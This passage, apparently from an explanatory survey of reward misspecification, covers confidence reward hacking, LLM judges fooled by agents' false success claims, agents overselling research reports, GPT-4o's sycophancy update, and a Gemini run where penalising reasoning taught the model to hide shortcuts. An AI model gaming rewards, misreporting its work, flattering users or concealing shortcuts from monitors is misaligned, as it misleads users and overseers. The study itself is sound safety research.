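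The researchers measured the effect with expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Both repairs gave lower calibration error than standard training, with similar or better accuracy, across two language models and six datasets. With the fine-tuned reward model, for example, one model's calibration error on school maths problems fell by 6.44 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 2.73.

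Neither repair checks whether an answer is true. A chosen answer is only better than the one it was compared with, and r̂ comes from a reward model that may have other faults. Under the second repair, stating the honest probability also doesn't earn the highest average reward. If an answer has a 70% chance of r̂ = 1 and a 30% chance of r̂ = −1, the average reward is 0.4 + 0.8(s − 0.5), which rises with the stated confidence s until s = 1. The model therefore earns the most by claiming certainty whenever the answer is more likely than not to be above average.

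### Why a squared penalty favours the honest probability

A reward can avoid this by penalising the square of the error in the stated confidence, a penalty known as the Brier score. Suppose a model answers one question and states a probability c that it is right. It gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared distance between c and the outcome. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − c)², and a wrong one earns −c². If the true probability of being right is p, the average reward is

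$$p\,[1-(1-c)^2] - (1-p)\,c^2 = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c = p. The table works this out for p = 0.7.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

Claiming certainty gives a slightly higher score when the answer is right (1 instead of 0.91) but a far lower score when it is wrong. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

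When the stated confidence c honestly matches the model's chance p of being right, the average reward is p², so the model also gains by raising p. The Brier penalty alone does not reliably provide this incentive. Under that penalty, an honest model gets −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.21 at p = 0.7, while a model that deliberately answers wrong and states a confidence near 0 gets almost 0.

### Which schemes a model can game

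*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and works out which reward schemes rule it out. Under such a scheme, higher confidence must earn more on right answers and less on wrong ones, stating the true probability of being right must earn the most on average, and an honest model's average reward must rise with its chance of being right.

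The next table applies several of their schemes to a hard question that the model's best attempt has a 30% chance of getting right. Under every scheme, a deliberately wrong answer with confidence near 0 earns about 0.

| Reward | Honest attempt at p = 0.3 | Can a model game it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness only | 0.30 | No, but confidence has no effect |
| Brier penalty alone | −0.21 | Yes |
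| Correctness plus Brier penalty | 0.09 | No |
| Correctness plus double Brier penalty | −0.12 | Yes |
| Logarithmic penalty alone | −0.61 | Yes |
| Correctness plus logarithmic penalty | −0.31 | Yes |

If k multiplies the Brier penalty, the combined scheme is safe only when k is at most 1. With k = 2, the expected reward for honesty is p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. A model trained on it would try the easier questions and deliberately fail the harder ones, and its stated confidence would look excellent on both. A smaller multiplier can't make the logarithmic penalty safe, because some question will always be hard enough that deliberate failure brings a higher reward.

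Tan and colleagues also connect these schemes to a quiz with an option to abstain. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering beats abstaining on average only when the chance of being right exceeds the threshold t. At t = 0.75 a wrong answer loses 3, and a model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.2 on average by answering. They proved that if the score is a weighted average of such quizzes over all thresholds, a model can't raise its expected score by misreporting its confidence. Correctness plus the Brier penalty is one of these averages, with weight 2(1 − t) on each threshold.

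They then trained models on questions about supplied documents and on maths problems. Some models trained on gameable schemes did deliberately fail selected questions, while the other schemes resisted this. The researchers could also make models lean towards overconfidence or underconfidence by choosing which error to penalise more heavily.

All of this requires a reliable check of whether the answer is right. If a reward model supplies the check, p becomes the probability that the reward model will accept the answer, and the best confidence to state is the model's actual estimate of that probability. A model that had learned that the reward model gives higher scores to long answers would then do best by stating high confidence in a long answer, even if it was wrong.

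### How a judge scores an agent's run

When a language model acts as an agent, for instance by booking a flight or editing files, its reports describe what it has done. Developers often have another language model judge the run. One such judge in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for judges of agents, has typical instructions. It receives the user's request and a record of the run, looks for errors, explains its reasoning and gives a verdict of true or false. Developers can use the verdict as a reward or to select successful runs for further training.

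The record may contain the agent's actions, its written reasoning and its view of the screen at each step. A full record is long, so most judges see a reduced version. Some read all the reasoning and actions but only the final screen, and others read another model's summary of how the screen changed. The reasoning is entirely the agent's own account, so a judge that gives it much weight is scoring the agent instead of the task object.

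*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 judges with human experts on 1,302 runs by four web agents. The tasks included shopping, posting on forums and updating business records. The table gives each method's precision (the share of runs it marked successful that really were) and recall (the share of successful runs that it marked successful). It also covers the hand-written rules that the original benchmarks used.

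| Method | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written rules | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o, with the final page's structure as text | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.3, with a summary of changes | 52.5% | 82.4% |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each judge approved were failures. An agent trained on those runs would also learn from the failures. The rules made the opposite error and rejected successful runs. When a user asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine, an agent answered correctly in a full sentence, but the rule rejected the answer because it accepted only the park's name. On one set of visual tasks, the GPT-4o agent succeeded in 35.9% of its runs according to the experts, 47.8% according to the GPT-4o judge and 17.4% according to the rules.

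Seeing the result of the task made little difference to the precision of these verdicts, which suggests that they depended heavily on the agent's own record. When the researchers gave a judge built on GPT-4o mini the agent's actions and reasoning but no view of the final page, its precision was 60.7%. Adding the screenshot raised this to 64.5%, and adding the page's structure raised it only to 61.5%. Actions are legitimate evidence, so this doesn't show that the judge relied on the reasoning in particular.

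Individual cases suggest that the agent's written reasoning can mislead the judge. One agent tried several times to apply a search filter, failed, and wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated the claim and approved the run. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that changing an agent's narration can change judges' verdicts even when the actions and screens stay the same.

Judges have improved since these tests, at least for phone apps. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compares 30 judges on 931 runs from six collections of tasks, and the best judge for each collection was 88.3% to 98.7% accurate. Accuracy and precision aren't directly comparable, because when successes are rare, a judge can be accurate overall even if many of the runs it approves are failures. The judges also missed some successes that weren't visible on the screen, such as an item deleted from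 a database.

### Success that the database contradicts

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with the state of a database, mainly in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight recent models. In one kind of failure, which Advani calls false success, an agent might tell an airline customer that a refund is on its way when the database has no record of it. False success made up 45% of the failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail.

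Five language models then judged a sample of the conversations under several sets of instructions. Advani used AUROC to measure how well they separated false successes from real ones. AUROC is the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. No combination of judge and instructions exceeded 0.65, even when the judges had the full task specification.

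Removing the agent's closing message improved four of the five judges, with the best rising from 0.576 to 0.640. The message seems to have misled them somewhat, but they still performed poorly without it. Three of the judges also rated failed runs as more complete when they ended in a confident claim of success than when they ended in an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The runs differed in other ways, so this gap is weaker evidence than a comparison of matched runs would be. If such a judge supplied the reward, an agent that had failed would still get a higher reward for claiming success than for admitting failure.

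Advani reports a similar weakness on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, where the best AUROC was 0.54. That figure is weak evidence about the judges because the sample contained only failures, half of which the agent had reported as successes. A perfect judge of completion would have rejected them all and scored about 0.5. The rate of false claims is more informative. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the 1,879 failed runs in which they recorded a status. Advani had excluded agents that recorded success every time they finished.

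A simple classifier trained on word patterns did much better than the judges on the customer-service conversations. When each method could flag 10% of the runs for human review, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. So the text contains clues that the judges didn't use. But half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or vice versa. It also relies on the agent's language instead of the database, so an agent trained against it could probably learn to avoid the telltale words.

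False success accounted for only 3% of failures in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. This fits the idea that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the result, but there was only one such set of tasks, and it differed from the others in many ways.

### Faults that leave the final message unchanged

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) uses a simulated support desk in which the correct verdict is always known. A script handles each request correctly, then a program introduces one fault and replays the run. Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged. For example, an agent may refund the right amount without first checking that the customer is eligible.

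A judge with 14 billion parameters, which saw only the request and the reply, flagged between 34% and 76% of the faults of these four kinds. It flagged the correct runs from which the faulty ones came just as often, so it had not detected the faults. Whether it flagged a run depended on the type of request, which was the same in both versions.

When Mohammadi showed the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs. But it rarely checked what the agent told the customer. In another kind of fault, the program added one of four invented promises to the reply. The judge flagged one of these promises every time, but caught only one of the 42 cases involving the other three.

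The result suggests that judges need both the record of actions and explicit instructions to compare it with the agent's claims. The test used simple faults in one simulated business, and the result doesn't hold for every model. A judge with 8 billion parameters flagged all 100 correct runs under the same instructions.

### Research reports that oversell the result

Some misleading reports contain no false statement that a judge could check. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a better way of training language models. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither agent had seen. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

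Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the better scores, although they had acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the results. Selecting the best of several runs can make a useless method look good. If scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention them in its own.

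The reports also described the new methods in detail without making clear that the methods did little or drew on existing work. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so a judge that checked each sentence against the experiments might have approved them. The Epoch team found the problems by examining the work itself. The test doesn't show that a learned reward caused the overselling, but it does show why a reward based on such reports would be too high.

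### Scoring the final state instead

A program can score an agent by inspecting what the agent changed and ignoring what it said. Advani's customer-service benchmark compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state the task required, and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. AppWorld runs tests on the final state of its simulated apps. A program can also check that the right files exist with the right contents. Changing the agent's closing message can't change such a score, so the agent half of the two-way test gives zero by construction.

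The check could also make honest reporting the best-scoring strategy, as in the quiz with an option to abstain. An agent might get 1 point for correctly reporting that a task is finished, 0 for reporting that it isn't, and −3 for a false claim of success. Claiming success would then gain points on average only if the claim had more than a 75% chance of matching the database.

But someone has to specify the right final state for every task, which is practical in a benchmark and much harder for open-ended requests. A specification can also be too narrow, as the rules for web agents were. And when the user only wants information, nothing in the database should change, so a wrong answer can pass the check as easily as a right one.

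Checks of the final state also miss how the agent got there. In Mohammadi's test, 175 of the 300 faults left the refund or referral correct, so a check of the outcome would have passed all 175. That share depends on the choice of faults, but studies of real agents have found the same weakness.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined runs by GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark. They looked for agents that broke company policy, misstated it, invented details or claimed actions they hadn't taken. Between 27% and 78% of the runs the benchmark counted as successes had at least one fault in how the agent followed the rules or served the customer. The share of tasks a model completed in all four attempts fell from 18–58% to 2–24% when these runs no longer counted as successes.

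GPT-5 identified these violations from the transcripts, and it was given the policy and the correct outcome. The percentages therefore depend on a language-model judge, the kind of evaluator that checking the database was meant to replace. The researchers analysed 131 of the cases by hand and also found faults in the benchmark, including some successes that happened only because the simulated customer behaved oddly.

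## Observations from production training and deployment

Checking a database against its required state works only for tasks that change a database. Most conversations with a chatbot change nothing outside the conversation, so developers train on learned rewards and users' reactions instead. They disclose little about this training, but OpenAI and Google have each described a case where it went wrong.

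### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

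OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described the training and testing in more detail. Willison (2025), a software developer who had called the first post "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage.

The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes an example it credits to Bloomberg, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and it wrote them. Most of the controlled tests of agreement used questions with a correct answer, but here the model went along with an attitude,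 and the harm came from encouraging it.

### What changed in the reward

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weight on each signal affects how the trained model behaves. Engineers often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model.

The April update changed the model's use of feedback, its memory of users and the freshness of its data, among other things. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Nobody has voted on the new answers a model writes during training, so OpenAI presumably used a model to predict the votes, which would make this signal a learned reward. The posts don't explain how the company built the signal or how much weight it had.

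OpenAI still considers the signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The formula for how optimisation changes the rate of agreement helps explain how harmless-looking changes can add up. In an invented example, the original model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time, the optimisation strength β is 10, and the old reward scores agreement 0.25 below correction. Three changes each raise the score of agreement relative to correction by 0.10.

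| Changes included | Score of agreement relative to correction | Agreement after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −0.25 | 3% |
| Any one | −0.15 | 9% |
| Any two | −0.05 | 21% |
| All three | +0.05 | 41% |

Each change alone raises agreement by about 5 points, so agreement would total 19% if the effects were additive. The combined model agrees more than twice as often as that, because the effect of the reward on behaviour isn't linear.

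OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post reports repeating the training with one change left out, or gives a rate of sycophancy before or after the update. The thumbs signal is a plausible cause, but the evidence can't separate its effect from those of the other changes.

The direction of the change agrees with the controlled tests, in which human raters often favoured agreement and training models against a judge that rewarded it made them more sycophantic. The episode also shows that the change was large enough for ordinary users to notice within days in April 2025, which a laboratory measurement of a few percentage points can't establish. But OpenAI published its explanation after users had complained, so the case doesn't show how often smaller shifts go undetected or undisclosed.

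### Why the tests before release missed it

OpenAI's automated evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally gave good results. No evaluation used to approve a release specifically measured sycophancy, although the company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance. The updated model harmed people by pleasing them, but the safety evaluations that could block a release mostly tested for harm by malicious users.

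The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with reactions to the old one. These users seemed to like the update. However, such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other things, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to the reward. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test of approval even if its advice gets worse. Held-out comparisons have the same weakness when they contain the same correlations as the training data.

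Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and didn't explicitly identify sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users' reactions were positive, a decision it later called wrong. The testers' comments were poor evidence about the cause, but their review was the only check described in the posts that raised a concern and didn't depend on users' approval.

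OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

The company said it would refine its training methods to steer models away from sycophancy and give long-term satisfaction much more weight in user feedback. The change in weighting could help when flattery pleases users at first but disappoints them later. It would help less when users remain satisfied with bad advice, because long-term satisfaction still measures approval.

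### Adjusting public votes for length and formatting

The two posts contain no figures on which answers won thumbs-up votes. The votes on Chatbot Arena, which also produce a public leaderboard of models, give a clearer view of what users respond to. The leaderboard's ordinary ranking came from the Bradley-Terry formula, with one strength score per model. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for style:

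$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\Big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

Here θ is a model's strength, z_k is the difference between the two answers in style feature k, and γ_k is the effect of that feature on the vote. The four features were length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and list items. For each feature, the researchers divided the difference between the two answers by their sum, so answers of 300 and 100 tokens differ by 0.5, and then put the results on a common scale. Ranking the models by θ estimates how they would rank if their answers had the same length and formatting.

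Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, while no formatting feature had one above 0.031. Between two equally strong models, a lead of one standard deviation in relative length therefore gave about a 56% chance of winning. This advantage is modest in a single vote, but it was enough to reorder models with similar scores. In the adjusted ranking, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The leaderboard made this ranking its default in 2025.

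The regression can separate strength from length only because each model's answers vary in length. If each model always wrote answers of one length, θ and γ would be as hard to tell apart as the weights on the arm and the puck in the two-feature example.

Even with plenty of variation, the length coefficient doesn't measure only bias. When the extra length is useful, the adjustment removes credit the answer deserved. The researchers acknowledged that unmeasured links between length and quality could affect their results. Rewriting one answer at two lengths, as in the controlled tests of reward models, handles this problem better, provided the content stays the same.

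The result agrees with the earlier finding that human labels favour longer answers only slightly. But it is about the voters, and a reward model trained on their votes could exaggerate the preference, as the reward models trained on WebGPT and similar datasets did. Adjusting the leaderboard doesn't correct such a reward, so developers who train on the raw votes still reward length unless they also adjust for it in training.

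### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that the model is cheating, for example by writing code that passes a test without solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning.

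Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model, so its figures don't describe a released version of Gemini. During the run, hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

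The 61% refers to words, and the number of shortcuts the model openly discussed probably fell much less. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and the 26% rise in telltale features means it took 126 over the same number of tasks at the end. It would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only 10%. The number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. This is a rough estimate, because telltale features may not rise in proportion to the number of shortcuts. But someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model's conduct was probably getting worse.

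The model's reasoning is a feature of the agent, like a claim to have issued a refund, and the solution is the task object. If a penalty depends only on the reasoning, the model can avoid it by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. For example, if a shortcut earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.6 on average, and mentioning a shortcut loses 0.5, the model scores highest by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

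| Behaviour | Reward before the penalty | Reward after the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest attempt | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

With the penalty, honesty earns more than a disclosed shortcut, but an undisclosed shortcut earns the most. A larger penalty wouldn't change that, because it never applies to undisclosed shortcuts. Penalising shortcuts found in the solution itself would at least make the reward depend on what the model does, though the model might then learn shortcuts that the check can't detect.

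Google also had a comparison run, which OpenAI's account of GPT-4o lacks. The run was similar, but the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in mentions. The quoted passage doesn't report how often the model took shortcuts in the comparison run. The 26% rise might therefore have happened without the penalty, since ordinary training can also teach a model to exploit its reward.

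It is also unclear from the passage whether a trained judge or a fixed rule supplied the penalty. If it was a fixed rule, the case isn't strictly a failure of a learned reward. The incentive would be the same either way, because the penalty depended on the model's account. A trained judge might recognise more ways of describing a shortcut, but it couldn't penalise a shortcut that the model didn't describe.

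The outcome agrees with the controlled tests of stated confidence, in which reward models scored hedged answers lower. The run at Google also directly showed a model learning to leave out the words that would alert a reader. The effect may vary in size between models. Cheng reports that Gemini models are generally better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which might make this kind of omission easier for them to learn.

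Google gives the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, argues in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that keeping to such a policy takes careful engineering, based on several incidents at Anthropic. Redwood notes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its case for safety, so preventing such incidents was not a top priority there.

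Redwood Research says that OpenAI appears to have avoided the mistake and that OpenAI's models seem quite willing to write down an intention to misbehave. This fits Google's result but is weaker evidence than the comparison between Google's two runs, because the companies' models and training differ in many other ways.

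## Attribution and interpretability: finding what the reward responds to

OpenAI could name a likely cause of GPT-4o's flattery but couldn't separate its effect from those of the other changes in the same update. Engineers with access to the reward model can change its inputs or internal values and see how the score changes. They also don't have to rely on the trained policy as evidence about the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a good reward can produce a bad policy if training fails, and that a bad reward can produce a good policy by luck. If a user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first and C above B, the agent still goes to A, so the error only appears when A is out of reach.

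### Gradients and the range of each input

The method that requires the least computation is to take the derivative of the reward with respect to each input, ∂R/∂x. This is the change in reward per unit change in x, for a very small change with all other inputs fixed. A saliency map displays these derivatives for all the inputs.

A feature with a small derivative can still have a large effect on the reward if the agent can change it a lot, so the derivative multiplied by the feature's range is a better measure of its influence than the derivative alone. In the earlier illustration of the spinning arm, the learned reward was −d + 0.05v, where d is the distance to the target and v is the joint speed. The derivatives are −1 and 0.05, so a saliency map would show distance 20 times as strongly as speed. But the agent can change d by only about 1 and v by about 40, so distance can move the reward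 by about 1 and speed by about 2.

Tien and colleagues did something similar for the real network. They plotted the derivatives at each time step alongside how widely each input varied during a run of the trained policy. The derivatives for joint speed were small, but the ranges were very large. An engineer who wants the warning before training the policy would have to estimate the ranges from the robot's physical limits.

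A derivative also describes the reward only at the point where it is computed. The feeding robot's reward had a nearly constant positive derivative with respect to the signed distance between spoon and mouth. That is correct in front of the face, but a sound reward's derivative would turn negative once the spoon passed behind the head. Finding the error therefore requires also checking positions that the training runs rarely reached.

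### Blurring part of an image

A single pixel usually means little, so for images it works better to cover or blur a whole region and score the picture again. Repeating this across the image produces an occlusion map. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell made such maps for two Atari games, using rewards trained to predict from the screen when the player scores a point.

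In Breakout, where a ball knocks out bricks, the ball was usually the region that mattered most. In the submarine game Seaquest, it was the score display. The researchers traced the difference to timing. Seaquest updates the displayed score at the same step as the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help with the prediction. Removing the display left the Breakout reward's predictions unchanged but made the Seaquest reward's much noisier, which confirms the pattern in the maps.

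The maps were a poor guide to how well a policy would learn, though. With the display removed, a policy trained on the noisy Seaquest reward scored 540, or 58% of the score of a policy trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the Breakout reward, whose map looked sensible, scored 90, or 35%. The games are too different to compare closely, but a map that highlights the right region evidently doesn't guarantee a useful reward.

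When an arm pushes a puck, the two touch, so blurring one often blurs part of the other. Blurring also produces images unlike any in the training data, which may account for part of any change in score.

### The case against reading maps as explanations

*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. It found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with any further experiment.

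The researchers then tested three such explanations by changing the state of the game. In Breakout, the map highlighted a gap in the wall of bricks, which fits the popular idea that agents learn to aim for gaps. But when the researchers moved the gap sideways, the strength of the highlight depended heavily on the gap's location, whereas the highlight should have followed the gap if the idea were right. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score almost throughout. When the researchers altered the score display in four ways, the agent's results worsened by different amounts while the highlight stayed much the same. Enemies also seemed to be highlighted more when they were near the player, but measurement showed no real relationship between distance and highlighting.

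These were maps of policies, not rewards, and the Seaquest map passed its test. I would treat each map as a guess until somebody tests it, but not as worthless.

The paper also warns about "fat-hand" interventions, which change something relevant besides the feature under test. Moving a robot's arm in a scene can easily do this, because the arm may hide the puck or cast a shadow on it.

### Hand-made inputs

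A tester who has a guess about what a learned reward responds to can build an input that should show whether the guess is right. Michaud and colleagues did this in a small grid world, where an agent earned 1 for moving onto a goal block and 0 otherwise. In each episode the goal was in one of two corners. The learned reward took as input a picture from before each move and one from after.

The saliency map showed that only the second picture mattered much. That was odd, because once the agent covers the goal, the second picture no longer shows where the goal was. The researchers guessed that the reward was high whenever no goal was visible, and they built three scenes to check.

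| Scene after the move | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No goal anywhere | 0 | close to 1 |
| Agent on one of two goals | 1 | close to 0 |
| Many goals added | 1 | negative |

The guess was right. This learned reward would be high whenever something hid the goal, much as a masked robot reward can be high when the arm covers the puck. Its training was unusually clean because the labels were the true reward.

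The flaw did little harm in the researchers' next environment, which always had two goals. The learned reward there was about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best option. Policies trained on it did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Michaud and colleagues note that the same reward would fail badly if the environment contained an object that deleted all the goals when touched. Testing a reward on hand-made inputs can therefore show what it responds to, but whether that ruins a policy depends on what the agent can do.

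### Counterfactual trajectories

Building scenes by hand is slow and requires a guess about what the reward responds to. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) generates the comparisons automatically. The method takes a stretch of the agent's behaviour and searches for a different sequence of actions from the same starting state. A person then sees both versions with the average reward of each. The search favours pairs that are short, similar to each other and far apart in reward, among other criteria.

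The researchers tried this on a reward learned from demonstrations in a simulated burning building, where the agent rescues people and fights the fire. They used a neural network instead of human subjects, training it on 800 pairs described by 46 hand-written features and testing whether it could predict the reward of new stretches of behaviour. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the actual reward, accounting for no more than about 36% of the variation. Pairs from the best search were clearly more informative than random ones, but each took about 15 seconds to produce, compared with 0.04 seconds for a random pair.

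The agent could carry out every generated trajectory, which isn't guaranteed with hand-made scenes. This is convenient for an arm and a puck, because the dangerous case is the arm moving without the puck, and that is always possible. But the search doesn't require the puck to stay still. If two versions differed in both arm and puck, a tester couldn't tell which one caused the difference in reward, so the tester would have to add that requirement. The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which is easy in a simulator and awkward on a tabletop.

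### The distance between two rewards

When the true reward is known, a tester can measure how far the learned one is from it. Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because rewards with different scales, or with different potential shaping, can lead to the same best policy. Gleave and colleagues designed EPIC, short for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, to ignore both differences. It begins by converting each reward into a standard form:

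$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here s is the state before an action a, s′ is the state after it, and γ is the discount. S, S′ and A are states and an action drawn at random, independently of one another. Any shaping term cancels. The next step computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over some set of transitions, and turns it into a distance:

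$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

In the two-button machine from the theory section, the true reward is 1 for acting while the puck is on the mark, and the learned reward is 0.9 for pressing right and 0 for pressing left. With γ = 0.9 and all states and actions equally likely in the random draws, the true reward converts to 0.45 if the puck ends up on the mark and −0.45 if it doesn't. The learned reward converts to 0.45 for right and −0.45 for left.

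| Button | Puck afterwards | True reward, converted | Learned reward, converted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| right | on the mark | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| left | off the mark | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| right | off the mark | −0.45 | 0.45 |
| left | on the mark | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The original machine produces only the top two rows, where the correlation is 1 and the distance is 0. After someone swaps the wires, only the bottom two rows occur, and the distance is 1. Weighting all four rows equally gives a distance of 0.71. The learned reward is the same in all three cases, so the distance depends entirely on which transitions the tester includes.

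Gleave and colleagues proved a bound that makes this dependence explicit. The true reward lost by optimising the learned reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R \rVert\, D}{1-\gamma}$$

where ‖R‖ measures the size of the true reward. K must be large enough that no transition is more than K times as common under the best policies for the two rewards as in the comparison data. If one of those policies does something the data never contain, no finite K exists and the bound promises nothing. The arm that learned to spin is a case of this kind.

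### Closer on the data, further where the policy goes

Tien and colleagues measured EPIC distances between the learned reward and the true reward for the simulated feeding robot, both on the data used to learn the reward and on the states that reinforcement learning reached.

| Labels used to learn the reward | Distance on the training data | Distance on states reached in training the policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
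| Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |

Anyone who checked only the training data would have picked the reward learned from noisy labels, which was worse on the states the policy reached. However, the differences are small. The distances on the training data, each averaged over three runs, correspond to correlations of about 0.95 and 0.96. A comparison of network sizes shows the same reversal with a wider gap. The larger network's reward was slightly closer to the true reward on the training data (0.210 against 0.233) but much further from it on the states the policy reached (0.707 against 0.598), where it was essentially uncorrelated with the true reward.

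No reversal occurred when the researchers hid the food from the reward model. The distance was 0.684 on the training data and 0.699 on the policy's states, compared with 0.165 and 0.309 when the model received information about the food. So the distance on the training data can be enough to detect a reward that has no access to the object. Detection is harder when the reward has access to the object but mostly uses something else.

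EPIC has other limits. It needs the true reward, which restricts it mainly to simulations. It gives a single number and doesn't identify the feature responsible. Its random draws also combine states that may never follow one another. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward on inputs outside its training distribution, where the reward's values are inaccurate.

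### Removing one direction from a language reward model

A language reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, before scoring it. If a feature such as length corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, a tester can find that direction, remove it and see how the scores change. Fein and colleagues did this with the five reward models they had tested for length, hedging and agreement.

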